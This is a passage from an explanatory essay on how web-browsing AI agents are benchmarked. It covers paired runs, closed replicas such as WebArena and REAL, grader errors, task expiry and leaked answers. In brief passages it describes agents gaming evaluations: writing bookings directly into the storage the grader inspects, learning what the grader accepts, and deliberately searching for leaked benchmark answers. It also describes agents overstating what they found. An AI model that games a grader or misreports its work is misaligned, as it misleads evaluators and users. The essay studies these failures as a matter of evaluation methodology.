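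The remedy is to run both agents on the same tasks in the same hours. If both run in April, they score 57.6% and 52.8%, and the lead of 4.8 points is almost the same as in January. The broken tasks lower both scores, so they have little effect on the difference.

Running agents concurrently does not remove every effect of the environment on the comparison. A new pop-up may stop an agent that reads the page's code but not one that looks at screenshots. The agents can also interfere with each other. If one books the only free slot on Tuesday, the other can't. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that when the effects of earlier runs persist in the environment, pairing software tests reduces variance but the comparison can still be biased. An evaluator can at least randomize which agent goes first, and can block the final booking request, as ClawBench does.

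A trend over time is harder to recover. Suppose a new agent, C, scores 60% in April, the same as A scored in January. The equal scores could hide progress, because C solved 62.5% of the tasks that still worked. Running C alongside B doesn't help, because C has to be compared with A's old score. The evaluator has to run A again in April. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recommends such bridge runs whenever a benchmark changes. The benchmark's maintainers test a few of the same agents on the old and new versions and check whether all the scores shift by a similar amount. Nobody can run the old version of a live site again, so the evaluator has to rely on the old scores, and can rerun the old agent only if its model is still available.

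### What "agent performance" refers to

Bridge runs are a small part of Zhu and colleagues' argument, which is that a score can't be compared with another until the evaluator has said what it is a score of. They ask evaluators to declare two things. The candidate boundary separates what is being compared from the conditions of the test. The candidate may be a model placed in a shared harness, or a complete agent with its own prompts, memory and tools. The condition policy states whether the evaluator holds everything outside that boundary fixed, or at least matched, or varies some of it on purpose. Each combination supports a different claim:

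| Candidate | Other conditions fixed or matched | Other conditions varied on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a shared harness | Model 1 did better than model 2 in this harness and environment | How a model's score or lead changes across harnesses, sites or budgets |
| Complete agent | Agent 1 did better than agent 2 under the same external rules | How an agent's score or lead changes across sites or budgets |

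The boundary determines how to interpret a change. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt and the score falls, this is evidence about the robustness of a model but not of a complete agent, because an agent with a new prompt is a different candidate. A difference that belongs neither to the candidate nor to the declared conditions is a confound, as the date was in the drift example.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of models requires matched conditions but doesn't require identical runs, and that repeated paired runs on live sites are one way to match them. This seems right, and it means that a realistic test on live sites can support a controlled comparison even though nobody can repeat it exactly. They also concede that a shared harness may suit one family of models better than another. A finding that one model beat another may therefore reproduce perfectly in that harness but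 fail to replicate in a different one.

The scheme doesn't specify which claim an evaluator should make. Someone choosing a booking agent for a clinic needs the comparison of complete agents, while someone checking whether a new model is an improvement needs the comparison of models. The two comparisons need separate rankings because the best model in a shared harness may not be part of the best complete agent.

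### Results that are reproducible and wrong

A declared and carefully repeated test can still give the wrong answer every time. Suppose an agent books the right appointment in 50% of runs, and a faulty grader also accepts one in five of the failures because it looks only for a "thank you" page. The measured success rate is then

$$50\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 60\%$$

If a faulty grader gives an agent a score of 60%, another team using the same grader will also get about 60%, and more runs will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test whose grader gave different runs the same score, so the agreement between repeats showed only that the grader was stable. Repeating runs doesn't remove faults in the tasks either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench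 Pro are broken.

A grader's mistakes can also change which agent ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of agents' runs with several sets of grades, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under human experts' grades, but GPT-4o ranked first under grades from a judge model, GPT-4o-mini. If the judge is consistent, its ranking of GPT-4o first will be reproducible even though it differs from the experts' ranking.

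The leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, a test on live websites, shows how such a fault can go unnoticed even when results are checked. All 22 entries have a tick, which means the leaderboard's team has reproduced the result. In October 2026 the team disclosed that its software had counted some models' responses twice, which exactly doubled those models' reported costs and left the others unchanged. Anyone who had rerun the agents with the same software would have overstated the same models' costs.

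## How are closed test environments built, and what do they leave out?

To repeat a test exactly, an evaluator must be able to reset the environment, and resetting a website requires a stored version of it. The test leaves out anything the stored version lacks. Since 2017, researchers have stored network traffic, individual pages, working websites, entire computers and imitations of commercial sites.

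### Recorded traffic and recorded pages

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to use real websites with a keyboard and mouse, but websites change. For *World of Bits*, they had crowdworkers write tasks as questions and demonstrate how to answer them on live sites. They also saved the HTTP traffic (the browser's requests and the servers' replies) and used the saved replies to give agents an offline approximation of each site.

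Such a cache doesn't change when an agent uses it, so it needs no reset. The demonstrations also show what a correct answer looks like. But the cache contains only replies to requests that somebody has already made. On a clinic's site, for example, the agent could open Tuesday's calendar if a crowdworker had opened it, but a click on Wednesday might have no saved reply.

*Mind2Web* (2023) stores more about each page but gives the agent less freedom. For each task, such as "Rent the cheapest SUV starting today", it contains a snapshot of every page the human annotator visited, a log of the network traffic and the annotator's sequence of actions. Each action consists of a page element and an operation, such as clicking or typing, and the agent has to match both.

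*Web Agents with World Models* (2024) explains that evaluators score each step separately and give the agent the correct history up to that point. The agent therefore never has to notice or fix its own mistakes, which makes each step easier than it would be in real use.

The score for whole tasks is much stricter, because every step has to match. An agent that matches the annotator on 80% of steps, independently, completes a seven-step task with probability

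$$0.8^7 \approx 21\%$$

*AgentBench* (2023), which includes tasks from Mind2Web, found that even the best models of the time had single-digit success rates on whole tasks. It used the step score as its main measure instead.

An agent can depart from the recording without making a mistake. Suppose a booking takes seven steps, and at two of them the agent has two equally good options, such as a menu link and a search box. An agent that never makes a mistake but chooses between these options at random matches the recording on six of the seven steps on average. It matches all seven in only 25% of its runs, which would be its success rate.

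*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) adds alternative valid actions to the answer key to reduce this problem. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that its agent's task success and choice of elements improved by 8% on average when the evaluation allowed for limitations in Mind2Web's grading, although the developers were assessing their own agent. Even with extra answers, the test still lacks the pages that the annotator never visited.

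Recordings also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes. An evaluator can still reproduce an old score on the recordings, but many of the tasks no longer match the websites they came from.

### Working sites, whole computers and replicas

WebArena, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, lets the agent take a different route from the annotator's. According to the AI Alliance's *WebArena Verified* page, its sites include an online shop and administration pages built with the commerce software Magento, a forum that resembles Reddit, and GitLab, where programmers manage projects. WebArena also includes copies of Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap.

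Each site runs in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. To reset a site, the evaluator discards the used container and starts a new one from the stored original. Scripts grade the 812 tasks by checking the agent's answer, the page it reached or the contents of the site.

A valid alternative route no longer counts as an error. The site's software can respond to clicks that no annotator made, and a grader that checks the final state accepts the result however the agent reached it.

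Resetting these sites is difficult. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that changes left over from earlier runs can affect later tasks, which also makes it impractical to run many tasks at once. For example, an agent that deletes a product in one task may make the next task impossible. The OpenStreetMap site needed manual repairs. Closed tests can also lose tasks over time. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the necessary copy of Wikipedia could not be downloaded.

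OSWorld (2024) tests agents on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose entire state the evaluator can save as a snapshot. Before each task, the evaluator restores a snapshot and a script sets up the necessary files. Afterwards, another script checks the result, for example by opening a spreadsheet the agent was supposed to edit. The agent can work across several programs, but only those the evaluator installed. Some tasks involve live websites, which a snapshot can't restore.

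In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 11 commercial websites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Uber. They fixed every price, message and available date, and locked the clock. Each site stores its state in the agent's browser, so runs in separate browsers shouldn't interfere with each other the way they can in WebArena. The evaluator can restore a site's default state by visiting an address that ends in "/clear".

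One of REAL's 112 tasks is to rebook the place where the user last stayed in London, for given dates, and remind the landlord of the earlier visit. For tasks that change something, a script checks whether the changes in the browser's storage during the run match a list of required changes. For questions, a judge model grades the answer against a rubric.

Keeping the state in the browser creates a possible shortcut. Garg and colleagues let agents run their own JavaScript in the page, so an agent could in principle write a booking straight into the storage that the grader inspects. The real Airbnb stores bookings on its own servers, where the agent can't edit them directly.

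When Garg and colleagues released REAL in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best in their own harness, completing 41.07% of the tasks. Anthropic's computer-use agent, with a different harness, completed 42.90%. People completed 96.42% with a limit of three minutes per task. One agent had to put two items in a shopping cart but clicked the wrong button for the second, then checked out with one item and treated the task as finished. These models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

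### When the grader is wrong

A working copy makes it possible to grade the outcome, but somebody still has to write a script that recognizes a good one. AgentRewardBench (2025) compared such scripts with human reviewers. On WebArena tasks, the scripts passed 30.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs and the reviewers passed 55.1%. Even if every run that the scripts passed was a real success, they missed

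$$\frac{55.1 - 30.8}{55.1} \approx 44\%$$

of the successes. If they also passed some failures, they missed more.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, found a smaller but still substantial error with a newer model, GPT-5.5. They ran it on 165 WebArena tasks with a limit of 15 or 25 actions. In half of the settings, they gave it written directions, such as which report to open and which dates to enter. They reviewed every run that the original grader had marked as failed, and changed the result only if the evidence showed that the agent had done the task.

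| Setting | Tasks passed by the original grader | Tasks passed after human review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 actions | 49 | 58 |
| 25 actions | 43 | 57 |
| 15 actions, with directions | 49 | 61 |
| 25 actions, with directions | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers recovered between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points. Common causes of the errors were correct answers in the wrong format and successful changes that the script failed to detect.

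These errors affected some settings more than others. When the agent had no directions, the original grading script passed it on six fewer tasks with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15. After human review, the difference was one task. An evaluator who trusted the script might have concluded that extra actions made the agent worse. However, Gan and colleagues reviewed only the tasks marked as failed, so the corrected scores still include any tasks the script wrongly passed and may be too high.

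*WebArena Verified* is a repaired version of the benchmark. Its developers audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected graders that checked the wrong thing. They also replaced substring matching, which passes any answer that contains the expected text, so "120 orders" passes when the correct answer is 12. The new grader compares numbers as numbers and dates as dates, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. With the one agent they tested, the repairs reduced false negatives (successes graded as failures) by about 11%.

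The repairs also remove some false positives. In an example from the documentation of ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent has to retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. The original grader checked whether the agent had reached the right page, so it passed the run. The new grader requires the agent to state what kind of task it performed and to return the data in a fixed format.

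ServiceNow's version also records the network traffic between the browser and the site. A script can grade the run from this record, even years later, without running the website again. But checking traffic can wrongly fail an agent that takes an alternative route, which is a mild form of Mind2Web's problem. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent, Baya, that can use a site's programming interface instead of its web pages. Baya can create the forum post that a task requires, but it would fail because it doesn't send the browser request that the grading script checks for.

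Repairs by different teams have also made WebArena scores harder to compare. *Surfer 2* uses its own corrected labels for 71 tasks and a different grading method, while *Web$hell* reports results on 789 tasks. The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract but 258 according to ServiceNow's documentation. ServiceNow's software attaches a version number to each result, along with codes that change whenever someone edits the tasks or the grader, so readers can check whether two scores come from the same test.

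### What is missing from the environment

A perfect grader can still only assess what happens in the environment. Most omissions make a closed test easier than the same task on a live site, but some make it harder:

| What closed tests usually omit | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|
| Pop-ups and cookie dialogs | Easier: nothing covers the button the agent needs |
| Slow or failed pages | Easier: the agent rarely has to wait, reload or check whether a request went through |
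| Logins | Easier: the evaluator logs the agent in beforehand |
| Bot detection | Easier: the site never turns the agent away |
| Other customers | Easier: nobody takes the free slot first |
| Staff, and users who can answer questions | Harder: nobody can explain an unclear instruction or correct an error |
| Features that the builders did not copy | Harder: a route that works on the real site may be a dead end |
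| Consequences | Usually easier: the agent can try again at no cost |

Experiments support the first two rows. *WAREX* added problems such as network faults and pop-ups to three existing benchmarks, including WebArena and REAL, and agents' success rates dropped significantly. A closed test can include these problems and remain repeatable, because the evaluator chooses when each fault occurs. For example, Garg and colleagues let evaluators slow down their imitation of Uber or make its search for a driver fail.

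Whether a test should include bot detection depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep automated visitors out. If a clinic's site blocks all such visitors, an agent will fail there whether or not it can operate a calendar. An evaluator measuring that skill is right to remove the block, but one estimating how many patients' bookings the agent would complete has to count the clinics that block it.

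Closed environments also leave out real people, so a success doesn't show that the agent can handle their replies. In REAL's London task, the grader can check that the agent wrote to the landlord, but no landlord reads the message. A real landlord might reply that the flat is closed for repairs, or offer a discount to a returning guest, and the agent would have to deal with that reply. Evaluators can add simulated users and staff, but someone has to decide how they behave.

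Leaving out consequences affects grading as well as difficulty. The agent that checked out with one item merely failed a run on the imitation of Amazon, but on the real site it would have placed an order that the customer has to pay for, correct or return. A grading script may also miss such harm. For example, a script that checks only whether the right appointment exists passes an agent that also made two wrong ones, although a real clinic would be holding two slots that nobody needs.

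Closed tests also leave out most websites. Xue and colleagues point out that full replicas of modern sites are hard to build, which limits the variety of sites in these tests. REAL has 11 websites and WebArena has about half as many, while Mind2Web could cover 137 because its creators only had to record pages. An agent's score on a few replicas may therefore depend heavily on how well it handles particular features, such as Magento's menus.

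### How a fixed test wears out

When WebArena came out in 2023, the best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of its tasks. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard now lists OpAgent at 71.6%, close to the human score of about 78%. Agents have clearly improved, but scores on a fixed test can also rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

The simplest reason is leakage, which happens when tasks and their answers enter a model's training data. For example, ServiceNow's documentation includes one full task and its correct answer, which is the number of successful orders in each of five months. A model that has learned this page could give the right numbers without looking at the shop's records. Resetting the site can't help, because it restores the same data that makes the published answer correct.

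An agent can also benefit from training on similar tasks without having seen the answers. WebArena's developers made its 812 tasks from 241 templates, so the same request often appears with different names or dates. Suppose a template has four tasks, and a developer assigns each task to training or testing by tossing a coin. The probability that a given test task has at least one close relative in the training set is

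$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 \approx 88\%$$

When test tasks come from the same templates as training tasks, a high score mostly shows that the agent can fill in a familiar template. The developer can avoid this by putting all the tasks from one template in either the training set or the test set. This still doesn't test the agent on an unfamiliar website, because all the shopping templates use the same shop site.

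Gan and colleagues' written directions, which described useful routes through the sites without giving the answers, provide some evidence of how much knowing a site helps. After human review, GPT-5.5 completed three more tasks with the directions when it had 15 actions and six more when it had 25, but neither gain was statistically significant. This suggests that knowing the route isn't enough to complete most of the tasks, at least for that agent. But reading directions is different from practising on a site thousands of times. Gan and colleagues also note that developers commonly measure the gains from training with the same automatic graders they used during development. An agent could therefore learn what the grader accepts as well as how to do the task.

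*Towards Internet Scale Training for Agents* gives more direct evidence that training on a fixed collection may not carry over to other sites. Agents trained on all the available human demonstrations from Mind2Web, or from a similar collection called WebLINX, failed to generalize to a wide range of real sites. Adding automatically generated training data from other sites improved generalization by 156.3% for Mind2Web and 149.0% for WebLINX. These are relative gains, so the agents may still have done poorly, but the gains suggest that the human demonstrations covered too little of the web.

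OpAgent's score is also difficult to interpret because the system combines several models. According to Steel.dev, Gemini 3 Pro handles planning, while a separately trained version of a Qwen model locates elements on the page. The increase since 2023 could come from better general models, a better harness, or training that happens to suit these sites, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

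Evaluators can investigate this by writing new tasks. Garg and colleagues say they can add harder tasks to the same 11 websites if agents master the current set. If an agent does much worse on new tasks that people find equally difficult, it has probably learned something specific to the old ones. But an agent that has learned where the buttons are on the imitation of Amazon will do well on both old and new tasks. To detect that kind of overfitting, the evaluator needs a shop the agent has never used, which could be a live site or one that software generates for the test.

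## What happens to a test when it runs on live websites?

On a live website, an agent can face a shop it has never used, with real pop-ups and other customers. But the evaluator controls little except the wording of the tasks, and even well-worded tasks stop working when the websites change.

### How quickly tasks expire

Mind2Web provides useful evidence about this because two teams later checked its recorded tasks against the live web. Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, checked 780 tasks about a year after the dataset's release. They found that 96 of them (12%) no longer applied because the websites had changed. The 47% that Xue and colleagues reported for invalid tasks and outdated routes dates from about a year later. If the same share $r$ of the remaining tasks went out of date in each of the two years, then

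$$(1-r)^2 = 1 - 0.47, \qquad r \approx 27\%$$

This is more than twice the rate Pan and colleagues found, but the two teams counted different things. Pan and colleagues had already excluded tasks that mention specific dates or times, which tend to expire soonest. They also counted only tasks that had stopped working altogether, while Xue and colleagues included tasks that a person could still do by a new route.

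The difference in definitions could explain the whole gap. When Pan and colleagues monitored their final set of 542 tasks for three months, seven tasks expired and the recorded route changed in another 11. If expired tasks and changed routes had occurred in the same ratio during the first year, the share of tasks with either problem would have been

$$12.3\% \times \frac{7 + 11}{7} \approx 32\%$$

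which is close to 27%. The counts are too small for this to be more than a rough check.

A test that compares an agent's steps with a recording is valid only while the recorded route still works, so the higher rate applies to it. If a test judges only the outcome, the task just has to remain possible. Seven of 542 tasks expired in three months, or about 5% a year, but Pan and colleagues had already removed the tasks they found hardest to define.

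Maintainers also have to find the broken tasks. Pan and colleagues' software replays the recorded steps and reports any that fail, and a person repairs or deletes the affected task. This maintenance took about half as much human work per task as the original annotation. Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the test usable, but agents tested a year apart face somewhat different tasks.

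### Why WebVoyager scores were so high

WebVoyager reported in 2024 that its best agent completed 57% of the benchmark's 643 tasks. By early 2025, developers reported 87% for OpenAI's Operator, 89% for the open-source agent Browser Use and 90.5% for one version of Google's Project Mariner.

Xue and colleagues tested a deliberately simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there. It never used a website's menus, filters or forms, yet it completed 51% of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager.

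The grading was also too generous. WebVoyager's judge model sees the agent's screenshots and final answer. According to Steel.dev, WebVoyager reported that its judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Xue and colleagues tried the same method on newer agents and found that average agreement with people was 73.9% using one judge model and 78.7% using another. The main problem was that agents' final answers included things the agents had not found, and the judge accepted them.

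Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They told agents to start on a given site and not to use Google, and people graded every run. The table compares the results with the developers' own WebVoyager scores, as collected by Akkil and colleagues:

| Agent | WebVoyager, developers' score | Online-Mind2Web, human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |
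| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | Not listed | 29.0% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| SeeAct | Not listed | 30.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | Not listed | 56.3% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |

SeeAct dates from early 2024, and three of the newer agents did no better.

Both tests use live websites, so the drop shows that scores can differ greatly between two open tests. It doesn't show that agents do worse in open tests than in closed ones. One reason for the drop is that Online-Mind2Web's tasks are harder. The search-only agent completed 22% of a sample of them, including nearly half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

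Task difficulty may explain most of the drop for Operator. On Online-Mind2Web, Operator completed 83.1% of the easy tasks, which took a person at most five steps. That is close to the 87% OpenAI reported on WebVoyager. Difficulty explains less of the drop for Browser Use, which scored 55.4% on the easy tasks according to Steel.dev's list, far below its reported 89%. For Browser Use, the grading and the choice of tasks probably mattered more.

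### Grading a run without an answer key

An evaluator can't inspect the database behind a clinic's live website, and the correct answer may have changed since somebody wrote the task. Pan and colleagues grade such tasks by checking key nodes, the steps that every valid route must include. For example, an agent asked to find the top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes may reach the list of upcoming films through the homepage or a search engine, and may filter and sort it in either order. The grader checks only that the agent reached the list, filtered it and sorted it.

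Where possible, the grader looks for these steps in the page's web address, because a redesign is less likely to change addresses than buttons. It has to check every key node, because reaching the last one was enough to show completion in only 46 of the 104 test tasks. Xue and colleagues object that the method still fails when a site changes its addresses. Pan and colleagues concede that annotators may overlook a valid route, in which case the grader penalizes an agent for taking it.

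For Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues instead developed a judge called WebJudge. Suppose the task is to find a dentist who opens on Saturdays and has at least a four-star rating. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements, here the Saturday opening and the rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. The software discards screenshots below a threshold.
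3. The model receives the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of the agent's actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

The second step addresses a weakness of earlier judges. A judge given only the last screenshot can't check whether the agent set the Saturday filter three pages earlier. But Operator's runs often produced more than 100 screenshots, too many for a judge to process well at once.

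WebJudge doesn't receive the agent's final answer, because false claims in these answers had misled the earlier judge. So an agent could open the right dentist's page, tell the user the wrong opening time and still pass.

When WebJudge uses OpenAI's o4-mini, it agrees with people on 85.7% of runs, and the success rates it gives differ from theirs by an average of only 3.8 percentage points. The success rates are closer than the individual verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For example, people passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs and WebJudge passed 175, but they disagreed about 49 runs. If $m$ is the number of runs that only people passed and $f$ is the number that only WebJudge passed, then

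$$m + f = 49, \qquad m - f = 184 - 175 = 9$$

so WebJudge failed 29 runs that people passed and passed 20 that people failed. A developer who uses WebJudge to compare overall scores benefits from the cancellation, but one who uses it to select successful runs for training doesn't.

WebJudge's agreement with people was also lower for the two strongest agents, at 82.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7 and 83.7% for Operator, compared with 85.3% to 89.3% for the other four. It might therefore be less reliable for today's agents than its average suggests.

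### Scores since 2025

Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen a lot since 2025, when Operator led with 61.3%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.8% for GPT-5.4, compared with 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. Steel.dev lists a score of 97.0% for a commercial version of Browser Use. Agents have almost certainly improved a great deal over this period.

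It is harder to say by how much, because developers graded these runs in different ways. OSU NLP, the research group behind the benchmark's official leaderboard, tells evaluators to start each task on the specified site, keep the agent's final answer out of the judge's input, and use o4-mini as the judge. But Browser Use's developers used their own judge for the 97.0% score, and Steel.dev notes that OpenAI's raw data is not public. Two other entries, at 90.0% and 90.53%, have public results for all 300 tasks, so outsiders can at least check them.

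For four agents, Steel.dev lists scores from both human graders and WebJudge. Yutori, the company that makes Navigator, reported most of them:

| Agent | Human graders | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Human graders ranked Claude 4.0 above Claude 4.5, but WebJudge ranked it below. For Claude 4.0 and the other two agents, human and WebJudge scores differ by at least 11.7 points, about three times the average gap that Xue and colleagues found. WebJudge may be too strict with newer agents, or Yutori's graders may have been too lenient.

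Princeton's separate leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* can't settle the question, because Princeton has tested no model released after August 2025 and has stopped adding new ones. The best score on it is 42.33%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness. GPT-5's other entry scored 32.00%.

WebVoyager has little room left to measure progress. Wizwand's unaudited list, *Browser Use on WebVoyager*, showed a GPT-5 agent at 90.6% in April 2026, almost the same score Google had reported for Project Mariner more than a year earlier.

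### One benchmark with many sets of rules

Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published WebVoyager results and found that developers had effectively run different tests, because they included different tasks, used different graders and defined failure differently.

Dates caused some of the differences. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and developers have to move these into the future. Many didn't explain how they chose the new dates. The choice affects the difficulty, because an agent that has to click through a calendar one month at a time needs more steps to reach a date eight months away than one next week.

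Some developers made tasks easier or removed them. For example, the developers of the agent Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although Akkil and colleagues say many were merely difficult. If Browser Use had attempted all 643 tasks and failed those 55, its score would have been

$$\frac{0.89 \times 588}{643} \approx 81\%$$

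instead of 89%. Its developers also checked by hand only the runs that their software had not marked as successes. These checks could turn failures into successes but could never do the reverse.

Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks and much stricter rules. Each task names the website, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script sets dates relative to the day of the test, so a hotel stay might always begin 20 days after it. "Open now" becomes "open at 10.00AM". A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the evaluator may repeat a run after an outage, but the agent's own mistakes and crashes count as failures. Pairs of human reviewers using written criteria for each task agreed 95.9% of the time.

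Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original benchmark. Akkil and several of his colleagues work at Emergence AI, which makes the competing agent Agent-E, so they had some commercial interest in this result. The difference also doesn't measure the effect of the new rules alone, because Akkil and colleagues replaced some easy tasks with harder ones. To isolate that effect, they would need to grade the same tasks under both sets of rules.

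Operator's success rate varied even more between websites, from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site. With 35 tasks per site, the standard error of the Booking.com score is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the 65-point gap. An evaluator could change Operator's overall score considerably just by choosing different websites.

### Location and bot detection

The same website may differ between countries. Pan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 through internet connections in three countries, using the same operating system and browser. On 104 tasks, it succeeded 16.5% of the time from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom.

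The United States and Singapore results differ by only five tasks, which could be due to chance. The drop in the United Kingdom is more convincing because the share of key nodes that the agent reached also fell, from 40.2% in the United States to 23.6%. Akkil and colleagues say that Amazon changes its language depending on the visitor's location, that sites in the European Union have to show cookie banners, and that the sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some places. Yet only three of the 11 WebVoyager results they compared included the country where the test took place.

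Akkil and colleagues recommend running every agent from the United States. This makes the scores easier to compare, but they may not apply in other countries. An evaluator choosing a booking agent for a British clinic should test it from Britain.

Bot detection creates a similar problem because evaluators handle it in different ways. Xue and colleagues left out sites with strong protection against bots, while Akkil and colleagues let a person solve the CAPTCHA. CAPTCHAs counted as failures in the tests of Agent-E and another agent, Wilbur. Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings, the websites block ten of the attempts, and the agent completes 63 of the other 90. Its success rate is 63% if the blocked attempts count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out.

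As in closed tests, the right figure depends on what the evaluator is claiming, so the evaluator should report the number of blocked attempts separately. Sites such as Amazon show CAPTCHAs only some of the time, so this number can change between runs of the same agent. If websites block more automated visitors each year, an agent's score could fall even as its skill improves.

### Tasks with many correct answers

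Many everyday requests have no single correct answer. If a user asks for a bag under $75 suitable for a full day of hiking, dozens of products may qualify, and prices may change the next day. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 77 tasks of this kind. It sets the criteria for an acceptable answer before each run, but lets the agent choose the answer and how to find it.

In one task, the agent has to recommend one to three studio flats to rent. EverydayBench checks the result in three ways:

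- A script checks anything it can calculate from the submission, such as whether the monthly cost is correct and within the limit.
- A judge model opens the web pages that the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims about rent and availability.
- The judge grades each part of the submission from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of poor, partial and full success, together with the results of the other checks.

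An agent passes a task if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. On the third kind of check, the judge agreed with two human graders ($\kappa = 0.628$) almost as well as the graders agreed with each other ($\kappa = 0.642$). A $\kappa$ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.55% of tasks. Huang and colleagues examined four high-scoring agents more closely and found that they often lost points for claiming more than their sources supported. For example, when a bookstore asked for ways to promote its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but its source supported only the public mention. Online-Mind2Web's judge would probably miss such an error because it doesn't see the final answer.

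Huang and colleagues also measured drift by saving one set of submissions and having the judge grade it again later, using the cited pages as they were at the time of each grading. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. The submissions hadn't changed, and repeated grading of another set of runs had given nearly identical scores, so changes to the web pages are the most likely cause.

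Huang and colleagues consider this appropriate because an outdated recommendation is less useful. That makes sense if a user reads the recommendation three weeks later, but an agent that reported a price correctly made no error if the shop later raised it. To compare agents, an evaluator should grade all of them equally soon after their runs, or save the cited pages. When Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days later and graded the new submissions promptly, the scores showed no systematic decline and the ranking stayed the same.

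### When the answers are on the web

An agent that can search the live web may find the test's answers there. Han, Mankikar and colleagues call this problem "search-time data contamination" in a 2025 paper of that name, which Akkil and colleagues cite. If somebody posts a benchmark's questions and answers online, any agent tested afterwards may find them, even if its model was trained before the post. An old agent that is run again to measure drift could therefore score higher without having improved.

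BrowseComp, a test of whether agents can find obscure information online, is especially exposed to this problem because every task requires searching. OpenAI blocked websites known to contain the answers, and reported that GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% and the earlier GPT-5.2 scored 65.8%. But it tested GPT-5.4 later and with a longer list of blocked sites. OpenAI acknowledges that the scores also reflect changes in its search system and in the internet, so the 17-point difference does not measure only the model's improvement.

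A list of blocked sites covers only the leaks that somebody has found. Suppose an agent would honestly solve 60% of the questions, and it can find leaked answers to one in ten of the questions it would otherwise fail. Its score becomes

$$60\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 64\%$$

Leaked answers can also distort comparisons between agents, because a more persistent agent may find more of them. A capable agent could also recognize a benchmark question by its unusual combination of clues, work out which benchmark it comes from, and deliberately search for the answers. An evaluator who reads only the logs of failed runs would miss this.

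Private tasks reduce the risk from leaked answers, and so do tasks whose answers change, such as finding a clinic's first free appointment. But the evaluator has to work out a changing answer again for every run. Questions with permanent answers are easier to grade, but a leaked answer stays correct.

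## Do scores in closed tests predict performance on real sites?

Suppose an agent completes 80% of bookings on copies of clinics' websites and 60% on live ones. The 20-point drop measures the effect of the live sites only if the tasks, the agent, its harness and the grader stayed the same. If the live tasks were longer, or if a person graded them while a script graded the tasks on the copies, the drop might have little to do with the sites.

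An evaluator also needs to test several agents, because one agent's drop in score is not enough to tell whether the copies rank agents in the right order, which is often what a developer or a clinic wants to know. Few studies fully meet this standard, but some change only one part of a test, such as the grader or the user. These studies are more informative than comparisons between the overall scores of different benchmarks.

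### ClawBench and scores on closed tests

Zhang and colleagues report a large drop on ClawBench, which contains 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. The tasks require the agent to submit information, for example to buy skincare products, book a trip or apply for a job. Participants proposed tasks on websites they regularly used. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that required a government ID check, a code sent to a phone, or a payment they couldn't safely stop. Eight models attempted each task once, with a 30-minute limit. All of them used the same harness, OpenClaw, and a fictional user's personal details and email account.

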